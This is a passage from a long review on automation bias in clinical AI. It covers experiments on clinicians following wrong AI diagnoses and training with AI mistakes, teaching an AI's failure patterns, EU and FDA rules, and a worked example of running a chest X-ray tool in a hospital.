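But people can check everything and still follow a wrong diagnosis. Of the 11 students who followed one, five had opened every reading they needed, and four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. In another experiment by Manzey's group, 18 of 42 students followed a wrong diagnosis, and 11 of the 18 had opened all the necessary readings. Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading once the evidence contradicted the aid. Training should therefore make people say what the evidence shows, since opening the right scan or test result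 may not be enough.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review that Manzey wrote with Parasuraman, concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias and that "simple practice" does not overcome complacency, meaning inadequate monitoring of automation. These conclusions seem to conflict with the positive results, but both can be true if "prevent" means "eliminate", because a few students still followed the wrong diagnosis after an earlier failure. Simple practice with a system that nearly always works also differs from practice on its mistakes, and may well strengthen the habit of not checking.

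The review links complacency to situations in which several tasks compete for attention. AutoCAMS is one, because participants have to record gas levels and respond to signals while they repair faults. A radiologist reading one scan may over-rely on AI for other reasons, such as the difficulty of judging the image, so a reminder to pay attention might help less.

### Proposals and exercises in medicine

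In *When AI Gets it Wrong*, published by the American College of Radiology (ACR), Hodder (2025) suggests that hospitals add their AI's misinterpretations to the case files used to teach residents. For example, if an AI labelled scarring from an operation as pneumonia, residents would use the patient's history and earlier scans to work out why it was wrong. In another exercise, residents would review cases that the hospital's AI had flagged for bleeding around the brain and say whether they agreed and why. The ACR's *Potential for Bias in AI and Medical Imaging* repeats the idea.

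Hodder wrote the article as a fourth-year medical student and reports no test of the method. Asking residents to explain their answers fits the finding that people can look at contradictory evidence without taking it in. But if the bleeding exercise uses only cases that the AI flagged, residents will practise on its false alarms but not on the bleeds it missed. The spacecraft experiments suggest that such practice would do little to reduce errors of omission.

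Two other papers propose similar training. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Education* describes a simulation with deliberately misconfigured AI, in which learners have to notice that something is wrong, question the output and correct it. *Flight rules for clinical AI* recommends regular simulator sessions for clinicians and AI together, modelled on aviation. It notes that the European Union requires pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years, and that some eye surgeons already rehearse a serious complication in "vitreous loss safety drills".

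Some medical schools already use such exercises. *Artificial Intelligence–Powered Answers to Questions in Genomic Medicine* describes one in which students in their first month critique ten ChatGPT answers, compare their critiques in small groups and get individual feedback on the references they cite. Everyone works on the same ten answers, so the teachers can prepare for the problems students are likely to find. The exercise should give students practice in looking for evidence outside the AI's answer, but a good critique written in class doesn't show that the same student will catch a mistake on a busy ward.

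Researchers often give clinicians a brief introduction to an AI before a study without measuring the introduction's effect. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, showed radiologists 50 example X-rays. In 2024, Yu and colleagues analysed results from 140 radiologists in the same project. The radiologists benefited less from the AI when its predictions were further from the truth, so the examples did not fully protect them from its errors. Because every radiologist saw the examples, we can't tell whether they would have done worse without them.

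The same analysis suggests that ordinary experience with AI does not replace training. Radiologists who had used AI tools before did not gain significantly more from the AI than those who hadn't. However, the researchers asked only whether radiologists had used such tools, and some who had may seldom have found out when their software was wrong.

### Choosing the mistakes

A trainer has to decide how obvious the mistakes should be. In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight radiology residents scored the severity of COVID-19 on 150 chest X-rays with and without AI. They resisted the AI's errors when these exceeded a set threshold. They had received no training on AI mistakes, so practising only on glaring errors might teach similar residents nothing new.

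Training time is better spent on subtler mistakes, as long as the case contains enough evidence to reveal them. In *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful for evaluating AI outputs?* (Waldock, Lam and colleagues, 2025), final-year students judged ten answers from GPT-3.5, five of which were wrong. According to *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model*, the students were only 56% accurate at identifying errors, when guessing would have given about 50%. Students at this level may need medical teaching as much as practice with AI, because they can't catch a wrong diagnosis without knowing what the right one looks like.

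Real mistakes from the hospital's own system are probably better training material than invented ones. Pesapane advises radiologists to write one line whenever they overrule the AI or give up their own reading for the AI's, which would produce a record of local failures within a year. The record could supply teaching cases, but it would leave out every AI mistake that the radiologist accepted without noticing. To find those, the hospital would have to compare the AI's past output with later biopsies, scans or diagnoses.

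A single failure was enough to change behaviour in the spacecraft simulation, where the aid had only a few functions and the readings plainly contradicted it. Diagnostic AI can fail in many more ways. A trainer could cover several kinds of mistake with a few examples of each, or teach clinicians to recognise the kinds their system makes most often, as *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) attempts with LLMs. Either way, the test afterwards has to use new cases, because clinicians may otherwise do well by remembering the answers.

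### Early mistakes and first impressions

Seeing an AI's mistakes at the start of training may protect people better than seeing them at the end, but it can also leave a lasting bad impression of the AI. In a 2021 experiment by Mahsan Nourani and colleagues, people checked whether kitchen rules had been followed, using an AI that recognised activities in cooking videos. People who saw the AI's strengths first relied on it too much and made significantly more errors than those who saw its weaknesses first. The second group avoided errors by relying more on themselves, but they underestimated what the AI could do.

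Expertise may change this effect. In a 2020 experiment by Nourani's group, people reviewed an image classifier that made its errors either early or late. Early errors lowered the trust of subject experts, and it stayed low. Experts who saw correct output first adjusted their trust to the classifier's performance as they went along. Novices over-relied on the classifier because they didn't know enough to spot its errors.

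This is a reason to show specialists the AI at its usual standard before introducing mistakes. But a run of correct answers doesn't protect clinicians by itself. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists began with ten correct suggestions and then followed many wrong ones, and nobody told them when they had been misled.

### Feedback after each mistake

In AutoCAMS, a wrong repair leaves the alarm on, so people soon discover that they followed bad advice. A medical exercise has no such alarm, so trainees who accept a wrong diagnosis may leave still believing it. In *Faculty-precepted AI-generated clinical cases in preclinical biochemistry*, a 2026 study, students presented cases they had written with AI, while their teachers corrected the errors and explained the reasoning. The students said they might have learned false information without this correction.

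Simply telling people whether the AI was right may not be enough. In the pilot study of mostly nurses, participants got this feedback after every case and still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. That average includes the early cases, before they had much chance to learn, but seeing the AI fail clearly didn't prevent over-reliance. Feedback would be more useful if it pointed to the finding that should have raised suspicion, such as the test result that appeared in the advice but not in the patient's record.

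Clinicians could also learn how well they catch mistakes. *From authoring to editing*, a 2026 framework for trainees who edit AI-written clinical notes, suggests that they rate how thoroughly they think they caught the errors and then see how many they caught. A trainee who felt sure of having found every error but caught only three of eight would learn that they had overestimated their own checking, which they couldn't learn from the AI's error rate. The paper reports no results on whether this makes trainees more careful.

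### When practice leads to blanket scepticism

Training that shows people many mistakes can make them distrust everything the AI suggests. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reviews earlier research and reports that people lose trust in automation after a failure much faster than they gain it after a success. A trainee who finishes training while their trust is low may reject good advice for some time, especially if the AI's mistakes are more memorable than its correct answers.

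The spacecraft experiments are a poor guide to this risk for the same reason that the lay experiments on warnings are. The readings showed clearly whether the aid was right, so people who distrusted good advice could easily check it.

The unrealistic error rate of a training exercise adds to the problem. Suppose that half of the AI's answers in the exercise are wrong, each case is a yes-or-no question, and a clinician can tell right answers from wrong ones with a d′ of 1, which is better than in any of the three studies compared earlier. The clinician gets the most cases right with a neutral threshold (c = 0), which means accepting 69% of the right answers and rejecting 69% of the wrong ones. If the clinician then uses the same threshold at work with an AI that is 95% accurate, they will be right in only 69% of cases, whereas accepting every answer would make them right in 95%.

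Clinicians would probably become less wary as they saw the AI succeed, so the loss in practice should be smaller and might not last. But trainers shouldn't judge an exercise only by how many mistakes people catch, since rejecting every answer would earn a perfect score. A library of only AI mistakes has the same flaw, because a trainee who knows this can reject every answer without looking at the evidence.

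A better exercise would mix right and wrong AI answers without revealing which are which, and would score trainees on both rejecting wrong advice and accepting right advice. Trainers could also tell trainees that the exercise contains far more mistakes than the AI makes at work, and finish with a longer set of cases at the real error rate, so that trainees also practise relying on the AI when it is right.

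## Teaching the cases on which a system tends to fail

Knowing which cases an AI tends to get wrong helps clinicians decide which of its answers to check most carefully, which an overall accuracy figure can't do. If an AI often misses fractures in one group of patients, a radiologist can study those patients' X-rays more closely and spend less time on the rest. Experiments with laypeople suggest that learning such patterns can improve decisions, but there is little evidence that it makes people reject more wrong advice.

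### Whom to trust on each kind of case

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time overall, but 95% of the time on four-fifths of cases and only 70% of the time on the rest. A clinician working alone is right 75% of the time on both kinds. If each case is a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, 1,000 cases divide as follows:

| | Ordinary cases | Cases that fit the pattern |
|---|---|---|
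| Number of cases | 800 | 200 |
| AI right | 760 | 140 |
| AI wrong | 40 | 60 |
| Clinician and AI disagree | 220 | 80 |
| Clinician right when they disagree | 30 (14%) | 45 (56%) |

A clinician who knows only the 90% figure should follow the AI in every disagreement, which gives 900 correct answers. A clinician who also knows which cases the AI tends to fail on should use their own judgement on those and follow the AI on the rest, which gives 910.

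That is a gain of only one percentage point, because the clinician is barely better than the AI on the difficult cases. Extra time on those cases would still be useful, since they make up 20% of all cases but contain 60% of the AI's errors. If a slower second look made the clinician 90% accurate on those 200 cases, the total number of correct answers would rise to 940.

Overruling the AI on cases that fit the pattern can do harm if clinicians also find those cases difficult. If they are right on only 60% of them, overruling the AI lowers the total to 880. A hospital therefore needs to know its clinicians' accuracy on these cases as well as the AI's.

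Clinicians share some of AI's weaknesses but not others. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) found that software for detecting blood clots in the lungs did worse on smaller clots, which radiologists also tend to miss. Radiologists therefore have reason to look harder for small clots, but not necessarily to trust their own reading over the software's. By contrast, *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2024) found that an AI's accuracy varied with the category of skin condition, while dermatologists' did not.

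Radiologists may have an even clearer advantage with rare diseases. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested fracture software on children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a condition that makes bones brittle. At least five of the seven radiologists disagreed with the AI on 86 occasions, and they were right on 76. In 52 of those 76, the AI had missed a fracture. A majority is more reliable than any one radiologist, though, so a radiologist working alone would probably be right less often.

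### How researchers find failure patterns

The simplest method is to sort test cases by a recorded feature, such as the patient's age or the type of image, and calculate the AI's accuracy for each group. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) did this for an AI that detects enlarged hearts, using 22,281 chest X-rays. The AI found 59% of enlarged hearts when the X-ray beam passed through the patient from back to front, but only 46% when it passed from front to back, which makes the heart look bigger. Radiologists could easily apply this pattern because they know which view they are looking at.

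An AI's accuracy alone may not show which kinds of cases it tends to get wrong. In one group, made up largely of men with a high body mass index, the AI was 89% accurate but found only 10% of the enlarged hearts. Its accuracy was still high because few people in the group had an enlarged heart.

This method also works only if someone has recorded the right feature. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Results by age group were reported for fewer than 19% of the devices, and information on race or ethnicity was given for fewer than 4%. A hospital may therefore have to test the product on its own patients.

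Algorithms can search for groups that nobody has labelled. The researchers used software to sort the X-rays into 15 groups of similar images. The AI's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded features. The range was wider partly because the software used the AI's own predictions to form the groups. In the least accurate group, the AI had labelled nearly every heart as enlarged, so it was bound to raise many false alarms.

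The researchers could not fully explain seven of the 15 groups. They described two of them identically, as images with support devices (such as tubes) plus something unknown, yet the AI found 39% of the enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. Clinicians can't learn to recognise a pattern that nobody can describe, even though software can detect it.

LLM errors may be even harder to sort by type of patient. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites research in which LLMs' accuracy changed when the same clinical facts were reordered, and repeated runs on identical input gave inconsistent answers. A list of difficult diseases won't predict errors that depend on how the doctor typed the question.

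*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* proposes two measures for deciding whether a pattern is worth teaching:

coverage = errors that fit the pattern / all errors

error ratio = wrong answers within the pattern / right answers within the pattern

In the worked example, coverage is 60/100, or 60%, and the error ratio is 60/140, or 0.43. Teaching a pattern with low coverage doesn't help with most errors, and teaching one with a low error ratio makes people doubt many right answers. A pattern counted as worth teaching in the study if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the AI is wrong in at least a third of the cases that fit the pattern, but the study suggests a lower threshold may suit medical diagnosis.

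### Descriptions shown beside the case

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested short written descriptions of an AI's weaknesses on 225 online workers in the United States. Participants identified fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or classified birds. They worked alone, with a sham AI, or with the sham AI and a description.

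Each person judged 30 items. The AI was wrong on one of the 20 ordinary items and on seven of the ten that fit a pattern, such as pictures of two similar woodpeckers. On those ten, people in the third group saw a note such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", so they did not have to remember or recognise the pattern themselves.

With descriptions, accuracy was about 14 percentage points higher than without AI for the reviews and 8 points higher for the birds. But for a hospital already using AI, the relevant comparison is with the AI alone, and accuracy was not significantly higher than that in any of the three tasks. The groups had only about 25 people each, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

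The clearest sign that people rejected more wrong advice came from the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answer did significantly worse on woodpeckers than people without AI, and adding the description removed this loss. On the other five patterns, descriptions made no significant difference. For the satellite images, people were already about 90% accurate on their own and could spot the AI's mistakes without help.

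For the reviews, people knew that the AI was probably wrong but could not judge the reviews well themselves. They could still have used the description by choosing the opposite of the AI's answer. A review is either genuine or fake, so when an AI is right only 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. People evidently didn't draw this conclusion, so a note telling them what to do might have worked better. Cabrera and colleagues recommend short descriptions that people can act on and that cover only common or serious failures.

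The descriptions in the experiment were also unusually informative, because the patterns they described covered seven of the AI's eight errors. Few patterns in real systems are likely to cover so many.

### Examples and learned rules

People can also work out a pattern from examples. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021), 150 online workers answered questions about Wikipedia passages with a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. One group of 50 first worked through nine chosen examples. After each one, they learned whether they and the AI had been right, and wrote down a rule. In the test, they either answered each question themselves or handed it to the AI without seeing its answer.

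Only 25 of the 50 people wrote the right rules. Others wrote rules that were too broad, for example that the AI was good at questions about people when it was good only at those about musicians. The average score, which gave partial credit for partly correct answers, was 58.2 out of 100 in the taught group and 57.6 in an untaught group that could see the AI's answers.

When taught participants handed a question to the AI, it scored 50.7, hardly better than the 46.7 it would have scored on the whole test. Even those who had written the right rules often didn't follow them. The untaught group chose better when to use the AI, which scored 57.8 on the questions they used it for, probably because seeing its answers helped them choose. Taught participants scored higher on the questions they answered themselves (67.6 against 57.6). So the examples may have helped people see when to rely on themselves,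 but did not protect them from relying on the AI when it was wrong.

Because so many people drew the wrong lesson, participants in the next experiment were told the pattern directly. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), an algorithm looked for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little. An LLM described each group, then used cases that the description wrongly included or left out to revise it. One revised description was "driving on a clear and uncongested highway during the night in various weather conditions".

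Online workers then took a short lesson on each group. They judged an example and learned whether they and the AI were right. They then read the group's description, the accuracy of people and the AI on such cases, and a recommendation to use or ignore the AI. They repeated any lesson in which they had answered wrongly. Other participants saw the recommendations beside each case during the test, and some of them had also taken the lessons. One task was to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs, and the other was to answer exam questions with GPT-3.5.

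| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With recommendations beside each case | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With both | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons significantly improved accuracy on the traffic lights. All participants, with or without lessons, had already seen a card listing the AI's accuracy for several kinds of image, such as 62% for images with one to four traffic lights. A table of subgroup results may therefore be less useful than lessons with practice and feedback.

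It is less clear that the descriptions caused the improvement. Another group practised on examples with feedback but received no descriptions, and reached 80.4%. The difference of about two points from the group with full lessons could easily be due to chance. The published results also don't separate right AI predictions from wrong ones. People with lessons pressed the "use AI" button more often (25.5% of the time against 16.5%), so some of the improvement may have come from accepting more right advice.

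The lessons had no effect on how well people did on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people could already tell when to doubt GPT-3.5 from its explanations, which sometimes expressed uncertainty. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* offers another possible reason, that the lessons may have taught inaccurate patterns. When it tested the algorithm on known LLM failure patterns, the algorithm's descriptions matched them only moderately well.

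The same study argues that the accuracy of people's final answers is the wrong way to judge the teaching, because someone may correctly expect the AI to fail and still not know the answer. In medicine, expecting the failure would still be useful, since a clinician who doubts both the AI and their own judgement can order a test or ask a colleague.

In the study, 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, were therefore asked when they would use the LLM. After lessons based on the 2023 descriptions, 18 of the 20 predicted its failures better. But everyone saw the same 20 questions before and after the lessons, and the study had no untaught comparison group, so some people might have improved on the second attempt even without the lessons.

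Some medical studies already train participants with example cases. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 mammogram readers watched a ten-minute video from the vendor and reviewed 100 cases that showed the AI's decision and whether the woman had cancer. The readers could have noticed patterns in the AI's errors, but they all received the training, so the study can't show whether the training helped them reject wrong advice.

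### When nobody tells clinicians about the pattern

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested how clinicians cope with a systematic AI error they had not been told about. They randomised 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to see AI predictions with or without heat maps. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused each patient's breathing failure.

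The clinicians first saw two cases each without AI and averaged 73.0% accuracy. They then each saw three cases with predictions from a standard AI and three with predictions from an AI that the researchers had deliberately biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased AI gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over.

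| AI predictions | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased predictions did far more harm than the standard ones did good. Heat maps reduced the harm by only 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which could be chance. Yet they clearly showed that something was wrong. For the AI that responded to age, they highlighted low bone density instead of the lungs. To use this clue, clinicians had to notice the highlighted bones and work out that the AI was responding to the patient's age. The heat maps in the Milan mammography experiment needed less interpretation, and they coincided with a large drop in over-reliance.

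AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. But the fact that AI can be biased this way is no more specific than a general warning, and the participants who knew it could not have inferred from it that this AI overdiagnosed pneumonia in older patients.

Every clinician knows the patient's age, and a single sentence could have told them that the system's errors depended on it. Jabbour and colleagues did not include a group that received such a sentence, so we don't know how much of the 11-point loss it would have prevented. Their experiment does show that clinicians are unlikely to discover even a simple pattern by themselves from a few cases.

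### Errors outside the pattern and after an update

Clinicians who know where an AI is weak may become less careful with other cases. Cabrera and colleagues conclude that descriptions made people rely more on the AI for ordinary items, although their results on those items did not differ significantly from the results of people who had the AI alone. Relying more on an AI that is 95% accurate usually helps, but it also lets more of the remaining errors through. In the worked example, 40 of the AI's 100 errors fall outside the pattern. If the clinician used to catch ten of those 40 without rejecting any right answers, and stopped after learning the pattern, the ten newly missed errors would cancel the ten-case gain.

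People can also apply a pattern where it doesn't belong. In the experiment with 20 people, lessons made participants worse at predicting the LLM's failures in four subjects. On questions about moral scenarios, the accuracy of their predictions fell from 64% to 12%. They seem to have matched the questions to descriptions that didn't clearly apply. A clinician who learns that an AI struggles with "complex" patients could make the same mistake. The mistake is less likely with a description like "patients with a pacemaker", because there is little doubt about which patients it covers.

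Error patterns also differ between models. On the same set of school maths problems, *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* found five patterns worth teaching for GPT-3.5, which covered 37.6% of its errors. For the newer GPT-4o it found one, which covered 11.2%, so a lesson on that pattern would not cover nearly nine-tenths of the model's errors.

Even a routine update can change where a product fails. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) notes that vendors update clinical AI and that failures may depend on prompts, hidden instructions and settings. Cabrera and colleagues cite interviews in which developers said that after they fixed one problem, the AI started failing in unrelated ways.

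Suppose that an update in the worked example makes the AI 95% accurate on the old difficult cases and 70% accurate on a different fifth of cases. Its overall accuracy is still 90%, so the change wouldn't show in that figure. A clinician who still overrules the AI on the old cases now gets 150 of those 200 right, when following the AI would give 190. The total falls to 860 correct answers, 40 fewer than if the clinician had followed the AI on every case, and this loss is four times what the clinician gained by overruling the AI before the update.

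## Choosing and maintaining safeguards in a hospital

Rules in the European Union and the United States call for accuracy figures, awareness of automation bias and staff training. None of the rules described here requires evidence that these measures make clinicians reject more wrong advice. A hospital therefore has to work out the details itself and check whether the measures help.

### Rules in the European Union

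The EU's AI Act classes most diagnostic AI as high-risk, because EU law already regulates it as a medical device. In July 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus softened and postponed parts of the Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the current text with the changes marked.

The Act requires vendors of high-risk systems to state each system's accuracy in the instructions for use, along with foreseeable circumstances that could change it. "When appropriate", they must also give its performance for specific groups of patients. The Act doesn't name a measure of accuracy, so a vendor could give sensitivity and specificity and leave the hospital to work out how many of the system's flags will be right.

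Vendors must also enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limitations, to override it, and to "remain aware" that they may over-rely on it. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The awareness requirement works much like a general warning, but it covers the user's behaviour as well as the AI's. Vendors have to document which oversight measures their system needs, but the Act doesn't specify a test of whether those measures reduce over-reliance.

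The European Union has weakened employers' duty to promote AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. Employers originally had to ensure "a sufficient level" of it among staff, as far as they could. They now have to "take measures to support" its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers explain in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. A hospital could comply by running a course that has no effect on how staff handle wrong advice.

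The literacy duty already applies. The rules on accuracy information and oversight will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Systems for triaging emergency patients are on a separate list and must comply from 2 December 2027, so a tool that also sets the order in which patients see a doctor may have to meet the earlier date. Systems on the market before the rules apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The European Commission can limit some of these duties where the law on medical devices already gives equal protection.

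### Rules in the United States and advice from medical bodies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that analyses medical images as a medical device. Software that works from written information, such as symptoms and test results, can be exempt from device regulation if it meets four conditions. One condition, explained in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so they don't have to rely primarily on it.

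To meet this condition, the FDA recommends that vendors describe in plain language how they developed and tested the software, and for which patients its performance is variable or unknown. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected patient data. This safeguard relies on clinicians to check the advice themselves. The FDA acknowledges that automation bias gets worse when time is short, so software meant for urgent decisions doesn't qualify. However, Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has not settled which decisions count as "time critical".

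Vendors may have to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation, but only "in some cases". This is a weakness, because physicians in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues could read an LLM's sources and still often gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one.

In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint principles, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agencies advise vendors to tell users about known failure modes, poorly represented groups of patients and software updates, and to explain how a hospital can test the device locally. They also suggest warnings that appear only at a risky step or when the input has certain features. Such a warning would carry more information than a standing disclaimer, but the principles are voluntary, and vendors can follow them without showing that the warning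 works.

In draft guidance, the FDA (2025) recommends that vendors describe the training that users are expected to have or receive. According to Taylor (2026), the agency aims to finalise the guidance in the 2027 fiscal year. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them once they are in use.

Medical bodies put more emphasis on local testing. In 2024, five radiology societies, including the American College of Radiology and the European Society of Radiology, advised hospitals to evaluate an AI tool on their own patients before using it and to monitor it afterwards. In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI that recommends monitoring and role-specific training. A hospital that followed this advice would learn how well its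 AI performs, but neither document specifies a test of whether training helps clinicians catch the AI's mistakes.

### A chest X-ray tool in an emergency department

Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs and gives each X-ray a flag or an all-clear. At night, emergency doctors act on X-rays before a radiologist has reported on them. Most patients stand for the X-ray, but the sickest have it lying down, which makes a collapsed lung harder to see.

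The hospital first runs the tool on a year of past X-rays, without showing anyone the output, and compares the results with the final diagnoses. All the figures are invented.

| | Standing | Lying down | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Collapsed lungs | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Collapsed lungs that the AI finds | 76 (95%) | 84 (70%) | 160 (80%) |
| False alarms | 396 | 94 | 490 |
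| Overall accuracy | 95.0% | 93.5% | 94.7% |
| Flags that are right | 16% | 47% | 25% |
| All-clears that are wrong | 1 in 1,882 | 1 in 51 | 1 in 234 |

**What to say before first use.** The hospital should first tell doctors what the tool does not look for. If software looks only for collapsed lungs, it gives a patient with pneumonia an all-clear, and a doctor who takes this to mean the X-ray is normal may miss the pneumonia. The hospital should also tell doctors the tool's main weakness, which is that it misses three in ten collapsed lungs in patients who are lying down. Doctors can act on this information, unlike a reminder that AI can make mistakes.

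Doctors may also wonder what happens when they disagree with the AI. Radiologists in the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues raised more false alarms when they believed the AI's results would stay on file. A department can't promise to delete everything, because EU rules will require hospitals to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Managers could tell doctors that they expect disagreement and will use the logs to monitor the tool. This might help, but nobody seems to have tested it.

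Doctors need to know how often a flag is right and how often an all-clear is wrong, for patients X-rayed in the same position as the one being treated. Overall accuracy is almost the same for patients X-rayed standing and lying down, so it would hide the most important difference, which is that an all-clear is nearly 40 times as likely to be wrong for a patient lying down. If the software can show both rates for the patient's position beside each result, doctors don't have to remember them.

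A general AI course may satisfy the literacy duty, but there is no good evidence that it would protect patients. A short session with X-rays from the trial run would be a better use of the time. Doctors would see the tool's real mistakes mixed in with its correct results, and learn after each one what they should have seen. The session should include plenty of collapsed lungs that the tool missed, because the spacecraft experiments suggest that practice on false alarms would not prepare doctors for missed findings. Locums who haven't done the session could ask a radiologist to check every AI result. If the hospital can't train everyone at once, it should choose at random which doctors go first, so that it can compare them with those still waiting.

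The emergency doctor makes the first decision. An on-call radiologist could then promptly read every X-ray the AI flags, and every one it clears that was taken with the patient lying down, without seeing the AI's result first. That is 2,472 X-rays a year, or about seven a day. They make up a quarter of the total but include 36 of the 40 collapsed lungs the AI misses. The other four would wait for the routine report. The emergency doctor still has to examine the patient and decide, because the radiologist will miss some of the same faint cases as the AI, and a patient who is rapidly getting worse can't wait for a report.

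### When to repeat training

Nobody knows how long any of these safeguards lasts in clinicians, so any timetable for retraining is a guess. Most experiments on warnings, disclaimers and accuracy figures lasted a single session, and the experiments on failure exposure tested participants at most a week after training.

Refresher sessions should concentrate on the tool's misses, because doctors rarely learn of them in daily work. At the tool's error rates, a doctor who orders 500 chest X-rays a year, with the usual mix of patients, will encounter about 25 false alarms but only two missed collapsed lungs, and may never hear about those two. Doctors therefore see regularly that flags can be wrong but have almost no reason to doubt an all-clear. A department could start with a session every six months and change the interval if doctors' performance falls sooner or holds up longer.

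### Updates and changes in the patients

In the United States, vendors can agree on a plan for future updates with the FDA and then make those updates without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* says such a plan includes labelling or certain notification requirements. In the EU, vendors of high-risk systems will have to list pre-planned changes in the instructions for use. Neither rule ensures that the doctor on shift knows about an update, so someone in the department has to receive the notices and pass them on.

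The hospital should ask for a contract that gives it time to test each new version before it goes live. It can run the old and new versions on the same stored X-rays and examine the ones where they disagree. If the new version finds three more collapsed lungs in standing patients and three fewer in patients lying down, its overall sensitivity stays at 80%, but the note beside each all-clear is out of date. The hospital should correct the note on the day the new version goes live, and tell doctors who trained on the old version what has changed.

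A tool can also become less reliable without an update. The FDA's draft guidance warns of data drift, in which the systems that supply the AI's input change in ways users may not notice. A new X-ray machine could cause such drift.

The accuracy figures also depend on which patients the hospital treats. Suppose the hospital becomes a trauma centre, and the share of patients X-rayed lying down who have a collapsed lung doubles from 6% to 12%. If the AI's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the share of its all-clears for these patients that are wrong rises from 1 in 51 to 1 in 24. The AI would flag about 13% of their X-rays instead of 9%. The hospital can track this percentage without knowing any diagnoses, and with 500 such X-rays a quarter, it would probably notice a rise of that size within three months. To find the cause, it would still have to compare a sample of results with the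 final diagnoses.

### What the override rate hides

Software can easily count how often clinicians reject the AI's advice. This override rate can rise after training because clinicians reject more correct advice, so a rise does not necessarily mean that they have become more careful.

The table shows this for 1,000 yes-or-no results. In the first three rows, the AI is 95% accurate. Before training, clinicians reject 4% of its right results and 40% of its wrong ones.

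| | Right results rejected | Wrong results rejected | Override rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38 of 950 | 20 of 50 | 5.8% | 932 |
| After training that causes blanket scepticism | 76 of 950 | 25 of 50 | 10.1% | 899 |
| After training that causes selective scepticism | 38 of 950 | 40 of 50 | 7.8% | 952 |
| No training, but an update makes the AI 98% accurate | 39 of 980 | 8 of 20 | 4.7% | 949 |

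The harmful training raises the override rate more than the useful training does. In the last row, clinicians treat right and wrong results exactly as before, but the override rate falls, which could be mistaken for growing complacency. There is also no ideal rate to aim for. With a 95% accurate AI, clinicians who rejected every wrong result and no right ones would override 5% of results, but so would clinicians who rejected 5% at random.

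Reviewing the overrides against final diagnoses is better, because it shows how many were justified. But it misses the wrong results that clinicians accepted, so the hospital has to check accepted results too. This is feasible for patients lying down, whose X-rays the radiologist reads anyway. For standing patients, only four of 7,528 all-clears are wrong, so a random sample of 500 would most likely include none of them. The hospital could look for patients who return within days with a collapsed lung, but with only four wrong all-clears a year, it would take many years to learn how often doctors catch such errors.

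### Checks with planted errors

Airports have a similar problem, because screeners almost never see a real bomb. Many airports use software that inserts a fake image of a weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. After responding or failing to respond, the screener sees a message that the threat was artificial. This gives screeners practice and feedback, and lets managers measure how many threats screeners catch.

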